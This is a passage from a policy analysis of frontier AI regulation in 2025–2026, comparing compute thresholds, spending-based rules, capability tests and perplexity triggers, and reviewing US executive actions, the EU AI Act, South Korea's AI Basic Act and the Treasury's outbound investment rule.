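The calculation assumes that Chinese developers progress at the same speed whatever Americans do. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the useful question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish what China achieves with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. As a rough approximation:

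loss of lead = delay × share of Chinese progress that is independent of American models

If a rule delayed American releases by one month and Chinese progress were entirely independent of American models, the lead would shrink by a month. If half of that progress came from American models, the lead would shrink by about two weeks, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for the new model before they could copy it. But they would have an extra month to copy the existing ones, so the lead would probably shrink by somewhat more.

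The administration's two positions are therefore hard to reconcile. If distillation is the main reason China has kept up, then a delay hurts the United States less than opponents of regulation fear, and China would close much of any lead gained from lighter rules by distilling the next American model. The security duties in the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 would not prevent this, because they cover the theft of a model's parameters, and distillation requires only its answers.

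### Whether trust is an advantage

Supporters of frontier duties reply that customers will prefer models they can trust. According to its parent agency, NIST, CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models had security shortcomings and gave censored answers. TechInformed reported that when British and American officials tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. A hospital or defence ministry has good reason to pay more for a model that outsiders have tested, and a legal duty makes a developer's claims about testing more believable.

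So far many customers have cared more about price than trust. At launch, Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and Chinese models have been gaining users in the United States. A company that runs an open Chinese model on its own computers can also keep its data away from China, which removes one of the main reasons for distrust. American developers could still have their models tested without a law, so the advantage of trust is a reason to require testing only if customers trust voluntary tests less than required ones.

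Events since January 2025 give little support to the idea that lighter rules widen the lead. The United States dropped its reporting order that month, and by mid-2026 the lead had narrowed. In November, after the EU had begun enforcing its rules, reports that the lead might widen again cited chips and distillation as the reasons. This evidence is weak because the reporting order had required so little, but it suggests that other causes have mattered more than regulation.

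Company records would be better evidence against the duties if they showed that finished American models had waited for legally required tests while a Chinese rival caught up or took their customers. Sales data would support the trust argument if banks and governments paid more for audited models after the Illinois audits begin in 2028, or switched less often to cheaper Chinese ones, because the audits would then have helped American companies compete.

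## Is a fixed compute number better than case-by-case control?

People who want duties for frontier developers can still object to using training compute to decide which developers have them. Critics of the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds say that a fixed number becomes outdated and ends up covering the wrong companies. Defenders reply that a fixed number lets a developer know before training starts whether the law will apply. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration began to control the release of individual models without any published number, which gave both sides a case-by-case approach to compare with fixed thresholds.

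### How models outgrow the measure

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which Ball co-wrote before joining the White House science office, makes a detailed case against compute triggers. Its main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Many people had expected OpenAI's next model to be much bigger than GPT-4. Instead, the company trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it clearly outperformed other frontier models, especially in mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in both, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train.

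OpenAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. This happens after the main training run. When lawmakers chose the first thresholds, the main run usually took about 99 percent of the compute. By mid-2025 industry observers put later training at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected the share to grow. Suppose the main run takes 9 × 10^25 operations and later training makes up 20 percent of the total:

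9 × 10^25 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26

At a threshold of 10^26, a law would cover this model if it counted all training, but not if it counted only the main run, as Heim and Koessler proposed.

Neither law would count the compute used when people run the model. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 100 times as much compute as one that writes 100. The longer reasoning often gives a better answer but adds nothing to the training total. Better training methods also make compute a less reliable measure of ability, and may partly explain how Moonshot nearly matched xAI's Grok 4 with far less compute.

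The latest evidence on the speed of progress comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed pretraining loss figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

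More compute alone would not normally produce this pattern. Under the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should bring progress that slows over time. OpenAI must have increased its compute unusually fast, improved its methods, or both. gw (2026) offered a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its main training runs for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing capacity within months.

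The loss figures cannot show how much each cause contributed, and with only 13 models, the steeper line is based on a few points. But a fixed threshold would work poorly in either case. If the cause was more compute, the threshold will soon cover many models that are no longer exceptional, and if it was better methods, developers will be able to build dangerous models without reaching the threshold.

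Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulators can keep defining training compute. They ask whether a developer should count computation twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They also ask whether the law should cover a new model built on a more efficient design that a covered model invented. States might answer these questions differently from one another, and companies would have a reason to choose the accounting that keeps them just below the threshold.

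Some of these questions already have workable answers. The European Commission's guidelines deal with artificial training data and failed experiments, and allow a 30 percent error. Continual learning is harder, because a total that included everyday use would eventually put every popular model over the threshold.

Any replacement would have to match compute's practical advantage, which is that developers can estimate it before training and officials can check it afterwards.

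### Rules based on a company's spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. In their sample wording, the law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

They compare frontier developers with banks. Regulators approve each drug individually because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole bank because it can become dangerous overnight if its procedures fail. An AI developer can likewise create dangers that do not come from any single large model. It might let a spy steal an important training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or run dozens of small models together to do what one large model could.

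A company can predict its budget about as well as its training compute, and the leading companies would have no doubt that the law applied to them. Anthropic, for example, was spending $1 billion on compute and infrastructure about every nine days in the third quarter of 2026. Disputes would arise among companies closer to the threshold. The sample wording covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models that reason about as well as a typical person, which leaves much room for dispute over what work counts at a company that mostly sells cars or cloud services.

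A company could also try to stay under the line by spending through a partner, although a law could treat closely related companies as one. Developers that spend little are a bigger gap. A run of 10^26 operations costs $139 million in the earlier example, so $1 billion would pay for about seven. A company could therefore release several models above the American compute threshold without coming under the law.

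Lawmakers can combine the two approaches by covering any company with a model above a compute threshold, then regulating the company's conduct as a whole. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers' safety frameworks to also cover how they secure and use their models internally, though it adds a test based on revenue.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test comes closest to measuring the danger itself. If officials worry that a model can break into a power company, they can give it a simulated network and see whether it succeeds. But the developer has to pay for training before it learns whether the law applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and that experts still disagree about which abilities and behaviours should cause concern.

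They also argue that a developer that owes duties only if its model proves dangerous has a reason not to look for the danger. The public still depends on developers' own research for much of what it knows about these risks. Government testers can reduce the problem, but they need access to the model and tests that keep up with it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities models need to speed up AI research are becoming harder to measure.

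The EU's rebuttable presumption avoids part of this problem. A developer above the compute threshold must notify regulators whatever its tests show, so it gains nothing by avoiding testing.

### Perplexity

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed another measure when OpenAI released its loss figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss:

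perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.904 is a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two or three equally likely tokens. Companies would agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The commitment would be voluntary, but a legislator could use the same number as a trigger.

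Perplexity's main advantage over a compute threshold is that it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it was a good candidate to be one of several measures. He also quoted a comment that perplexity was much better than compute alone for pacing development, because efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

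Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them: loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the figure by how they set up training or format the test, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

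The summary includes these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss after the main training run | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

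Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's further worry that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much AI contributes to building new models and whether people are getting better at monitoring them.

Another problem with perplexity as a legal trigger is that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the figures fall but not the figures themselves. A regulator would have to choose a common set of texts and keep it out of every developer's training data.

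| Trigger | Can a developer predict whether it applies? | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training | Use better methods, or more computation at the time of use |
| Company spending | Yes, except near the line | Develop cheaply, or spend through partners |
| Capability test | Not with confidence until the model exists | Avoid looking for dangerous abilities |
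| Perplexity | Roughly, if training methods stay the same | Rely on reinforcement learning |

Compute is the most predictable of the four options, but the usual way to stay under a compute threshold is to train more efficiently, which every developer is trying to do anyway. Compute is therefore a poor guide to which model is most dangerous. It is still a reasonable way to decide which developers must report to officials, especially if officials can add models that fall below the threshold.

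### The June 2026 order

The US government chose a capability test and kept it secret. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. He wrote that the United States led in AI partly because it refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but that advanced models raised new national security considerations.

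Trump gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, after consulting other officials. Under a voluntary framework, developers could ask whether a model in development was covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help choose. Trump also included a clause stating that these provisions may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

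The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order does not limit how much longer the public might have to wait. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model and that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also warned that government files on these models might attract attackers, a risk that Biden's reporting rule had also carried.

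### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

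The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic argued in June that the method had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It wrote that no developer could make safeguards that nobody would ever bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

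Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders cannot check what the government knew. The company wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on the release of these and future models. Anthropic's promise about future models may matter more than the 19 days of lost access.

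The AI Diffusion Rule, which the same department had abandoned as too bureaucratic, would have been milder in this respect. Its control on model parameters let companies sell access worldwide from American data centres. The June directive stopped both that access and the company's domestic sales.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. He thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

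In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The AI Now Institute said that only the participating companies, which it named as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would learn the details. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. They have good reason to be, because a company approaching the frontier cannot design a model to meet rules that only its larger rivals have read. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued for information about the framework.

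### Was this licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare, Adam Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner asked which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to Britain because its AI Security Institute relies on companies for early access to their models.

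Conner argued at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that although no single step created a licence, together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can use it. In Conner's view, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. Conner also feared that a president could play favourites, for instance by secretly giving one party's campaign early access to a model, or by delaying a company whose rival his family had invested in.

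Conner works for a think tank that opposes the administration, and the examples of favouritism are hypothetical. But critics on the right made similar complaints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Fortune that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

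"Licensing" accurately describes what happened to Anthropic, because Lutnick wrote in his letter that the two models no longer needed an export licence. The term is less certain to fit OpenAI, which accepted a request that had no known legal force. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to turn the June order into a permit system, since Trump had not cited a law that would support one. But courts would protect only a company willing to sue, and a developer may prefer a two-week wait to a longer court fight with the government.

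### The administration's defence

Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries would misuse the most advanced models. The officials said they had rejected permanent regulation and were working with companies on a specific danger. The order covered only cyber abilities, and the government lifted its only known directive against a released model in less than three weeks.

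Case-by-case control also lets officials respond to a new danger before Congress can write a law about it, an advantage the administration could claim. A compute threshold would not have revealed that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, because compute does not measure how well safeguards work. Keeping a benchmark classified makes sense too, since developers could train their models to do well on a public one and foreign hackers could learn from its contents.

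This defence justifies an emergency power and a secret test, but not hiding who must take the test, how long the review lasts or how a company can appeal. Tech Policy Press suggested that officials keep their tests classified but publish and update a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

### Were developers freer?

| A developer's question | Biden's order | The Trump administration's approach in 2026 |
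|---|---|---|
| Does this apply to my model? | Yes, above a published 10^26 operations | Depends on a classified benchmark and the NSA director |
| What do I have to provide? | Reports on training, security and test results | Early access to the model, officially voluntary |
| Can the government hold up my release? | The order gave it no such power | It asked OpenAI to limit one, and ordered Anthropic to suspend two models |
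| Can I read the rules? | Yes | The order, yes; the finished framework, only if taking part |

Most developers were freer than under Biden's order. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations no longer had to file any reports with the federal government if the model's hacking abilities were unremarkable. The few companies with the strongest models were less free than under the order, although the 2025 changes were supposed to release them from regulation. They also still had to comply with the European and Californian rules.

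Case-by-case control worked against the administration's own goal of competing with China. A 30-day hold on every release would cut into a lead of only a few months, while the reporting rules in Biden's order did not require developers to wait. The risk analysts at RANE (2026) warned that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals abroad. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some people in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's case-by-case interventions as a "shadow AI policy" that left companies very uncertain.

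But keeping Biden's order would not have prevented the action against Anthropic, because the order gave developers a clear reporting threshold but did not limit the government's export powers. To get predictable treatment, developers would need a law that also sets out when officials can stop a release and how a company can challenge that decision. The FRONTIER Act would do this for imminent catastrophic risks and would use a compute number to decide which companies it covers.

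## Did compute triggers survive only as transparency duties?

Despite the victories that opponents of frontier rules won in 2025, compute triggers survived as more than transparency duties in Europe, South Korea and American investment control. In the American states, they survived almost entirely as transparency duties, which make developers disclose information without requiring any level of safety. On the last day of 2025, the only compute trigger that a government was applying with penalties was a US Treasury rule that bans some investments in Chinese AI developers.

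### The triggers on 31 December 2025

The table uses the five steps from the first section: report to government (1), publish (2), test and mitigate (3), submit to audit (4), and obtain permission or refrain (5).

| Rule | Number | Who is bound | Step | Status on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Above 10^25 FLOP | Developers that offer the model in the EU | 1 and 3 | In force without penalties |
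| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose | The same | 2 | In force without penalties |
| US Treasury outbound investment rule | Above 10^23 for notice; above 10^25, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for a ban | American investors in Chinese developers | 1 and 5 | In force with penalties |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, control on model weights | Above 10^26 operations, closed models only | Exporters of the weights | 5 | On the books, but officials refused to enforce it |
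| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Developers, with heavier duties for large ones | 1 and 2 | Enacted, effective the next day |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some smaller models trained from them | Large developers | 1, 2, 3 and 5 as signed; 1 and 2 as agreed | Enacted and waiting |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, in a draft decree | Developers whose systems may affect users in Korea | 1 and 3 | Enacted, effective 22 January 2026 |

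New York's entry has two parts because the signed text still banned unreasonably risky releases on 31 December, although Governor Hochul and the legislators had already agreed to replace it.

None of these rules required an outside audit at the end of 2025. Illinois filled that gap in July 2026.

No other country appears to have had a compute trigger in law by then. Vietnam passed its first AI law on 10 December 2025. According to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025), the law sorts AI into three levels of risk and does not require providers of high-risk systems to apply for permission to operate. Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI. Brazil's Senate had passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not yet voted on it.

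### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act promotes and regulates the AI industry, with separate duties for AI-generated content, AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and medicine, and systems trained with a very large amount of compute. Legislators left the compute threshold to a presidential decree.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT proposed a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, one day before the Act took effect.

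Eichen explains in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a system that crosses the compute threshold falls under the law only if it also uses state-of-the-art technology and has the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. A developer whose model has fallen behind the frontier could therefore argue that the duties do not apply. Developers can make a similar argument in the EU, but they must first notify the Commission and then persuade it.

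Few systems meet the compute standard. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported in September 2025 that, according to the ministry, no model in the world yet met it, but Epoch AI's estimates put xAI's Grok-3 well above it. No Korean model was close, so the duties would fall on foreign companies, at least at first.

A developer covered by the law must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The ministry's non-binding guidelines describe how. According to Eichen, the developer should look for risks in research, past incidents and tests in which people try to make the system misbehave. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams should then judge how severe and likely each risk is. After taking precautions, the developer should repeat the assessment to check that they worked, and it should update its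 records every quarter.

The developer must also have a system for detecting and handling safety incidents, which include harmful outputs, leaks of personal data and loss of control. Under the guidelines, it reports an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, its initial response within seven days and the resolution within 15 days. California usually allows 15 days for the first report.

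The developer must also send documents describing its precautions to the ministry within three months of determining that the system is covered. If it changes the system in a way that increases the risk, or discovers a new risk, it has one month to send more documents.

A company that modifies someone else's system can also take on these duties, for instance by retraining at least a third of the parameters. Foreign developers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they are big enough. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, a developer is big enough if it has about $6.6 million in AI revenue, about $662 million in total revenue, or an average of a million daily users in Korea.

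### The Korean grace period

The competitiveness argument also reached South Korea. In April 2025 a group of legislators proposed delaying the Act's enforcement for three years, but their bill did not get through committee. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours innovation-friendly rules, called the compute threshold blunt and objected that Korea was burdening companies with procedural paperwork instead of judging how their systems perform.

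In December 2025 the South Korean ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to apply them flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The rules for AI in sensitive areas worried companies across the economy, and the ministry's guidelines had greatly narrowed them. The ministry changed little in the frontier duties, which applied to only a handful of developers. The EU similarly delayed its high-risk rules and kept those for the largest models.

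The main concession was a grace period of at least a year. The International Trade Administration writes that the ministry will generally put off investigations and fines during this time, except for serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Officials may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

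Eichen points out that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during the grace period. It will rarely do so, because it would usually have to investigate first. Even after the grace period, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A frontier developer pays more than that each month to one employee on a $300,000 salary.

### The Treasury's outbound investment rule

The Treasury rule took effect on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before President Biden left office. It covers American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum computing or AI, including companies in Hong Kong and Macau. It requires investors to notify the Treasury of some transactions and prohibits others. The legal duty falls on the investor, but the trigger depends on what the Chinese developer has trained.

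For AI, the rule applies based on a model's purpose and the compute used to train it. It bans investment in a company that develops AI for military use or mass surveillance, however small the model. It also bans investment in a company that develops any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Below those levels, the investor must notify the Treasury if the model was trained with more than 10^23 operations or if the developer intends it for certain purposes, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

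The Treasury set the notice threshold very low, at 10^23 operations. LexBlog reported that it also considered 10^24 and 10^25. At the rental prices in the earlier worked example, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $139,000. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about seven times that much compute, so a Chinese start-up with a model of that size would be above the threshold.

Suppose an American venture fund wants to buy a stake in one of three Chinese developers. By Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025:

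| Developer | Largest model in Epoch's comparison | Result under the compute tests |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 | Banned |
| Moonshot | 4.2 × 10^24 | Allowed, with notice to the Treasury |
| DeepSeek | 3.8 × 10^24 | Allowed, with notice to the Treasury |

The rule generally exempts shares bought on a stock exchange, so Americans can still buy Alibaba's listed shares, but the ban would apply to a joint venture with Alibaba to develop such a model. The investor must also make a reasonable effort to find out how much compute the developer used, which Chinese companies seldom publish. If Epoch's estimate for Alibaba were too high by its usual factor of 2.2, the true figure would be about 6.8 × 10^24, and the compute test would no longer ban the deal.

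An American therefore only had to notify the Treasury to invest in DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed Washington, unless the company's purposes brought the investment under the ban.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but not the one behind this rule. His administration reviewed the investment programme, and on 18 December 2025 he signed a law that expanded it, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), as part of the annual defence bill. Because the programme now has a basis in statute, a later president cannot end it just by revoking an order.

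The Act adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the list of covered technologies, according to Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025). Pillsbury notes that it applies to countries besides China. The Act authorises $150 million for the programme in each of the next two fiscal years, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026).

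The COINS Act did not change the compute thresholds immediately. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write new regulations, and the existing ones stay in force until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The new regulations could raise, lower or drop the thresholds. In *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025), Covington interprets the Act as giving the Treasury flexibility to resolve conflicts between the statute and the existing regulations.

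### Testing the thesis law by law

The claim that compute triggers survived only as transparency duties fits the American state laws best, but not perfectly, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. New York's law, as amended in 2026, fits about as well.

The yearly audit that Illinois added in 2026 is only a small step towards substantive regulation, because it does not make a developer's promises any stricter.

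In the EU, compute triggers survived as more than transparency duties, because developers of the largest models must also reduce the risks they find. The Commission can now order a developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's sale, so these duties are more than detailed paperwork, even though the Code of Practice lets each developer define acceptable risk. SB 53 gives California no power to do either.

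South Korea's law, at least as written, also goes beyond transparency. It requires developers to reduce risks, and the ministry can order a developer to correct a violation or suspend the activity. But Korea has no general ban on releasing dangerous systems and sets no maximum level of risk, so the duty belongs on the third step of the scale, not the fifth.

The Treasury rule does more than impose transparency duties. It bans deals above its higher compute thresholds, even if the investor discloses them. The lower threshold does trigger a disclosure duty, partly so that officials can monitor investments they might later want to ban.

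The AI Diffusion Rule is a partial exception in the other direction, because its licensing requirement remained in the regulations but was not enforced before its repeal in November 2026. The repeal removed a compute-triggered restriction meant to keep American technology from China, while Congress strengthened another that restricted American investment there.

Much of this pattern follows from which companies the rules burden. The Treasury rule denies funding to Chinese developers. The EU's duties fall mostly on American companies, and Korea's would initially have fallen entirely on foreign companies. California, home to most of the leading American developers, chose a light law. New York fits this explanation less well, since it also ended up with a light law but has fewer developers to protect.

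By March 2026, the compute triggers that American governments still applied to American developers imposed almost nothing but transparency duties.

### Are duties without penalties only disclosure?

A defender of the broader thesis can object that Europe and Korea had substantive duties only on paper. In December 2025 the European Commission could not yet fine a model developer, and the Korean duties were about to begin with a grace period. A developer that ignored these duties would not have been fined, so in practice cautious companies described what they were already doing. Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* made a similar complaint about the Korean draft.

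The objection is right that developers lacked pressure to comply, but that does not make the duties to reduce risks disclosure duties. The disclosure duties carried no penalties either. During the EU's first year, a developer could have ignored the duty to notify the Commission as safely as the duty to reduce risks. Without penalties, both were closer to requests, one for notification and the other for risk reduction.

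A delayed penalty also affects behaviour before it takes effect. A developer planning to release a model in late 2026 had to consider the rules that would apply on the release date, and testing or security measures can take months to prepare. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo made this point about the Korean grace period in 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, writing that the government had deferred the sanctions but not the duties. It is hard to know how much developers did because of the coming penalties, since many already tested their models voluntarily.

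In Europe, the objection became much weaker on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model developers. The Commission has so far used its powers mainly to ask for information, including from OpenAI and Anthropic, and is not known to have fined a developer for failing to reduce a risk.

The outcomes of those two cases will be better evidence than the requests themselves. If the Commission penalises a company for poor risk assessment, the European duties will have proved substantive in practice. If it only ever penalises companies for late or incomplete answers, the sceptics will have been largely right about how the law works, though wrong about what it requires.

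The objection remains much stronger in Korea. The grace period lasts until at least January 2027, the fines are tiny, and it is unclear how many systems meet all three criteria. The law therefore gives a large company little financial reason to comply, though it might still do so to keep good relations with the ministry or avoid public criticism.

Korean legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party, would go further than the current law by letting the government designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that the current law deals inadequately with such models. Other bills would lighten the rules, for instance by dropping the labelling duty when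 AI has only corrected an image's colours.

In November the government's AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). It made an exception for defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover, and plans separate legislation for them. Any stronger civilian duties for frontier developers are therefore likely to come through amendments to the Basic Act. Legislators could keep the 10^26 threshold, add designation by officials as the EU has done, or replace the threshold altogether.
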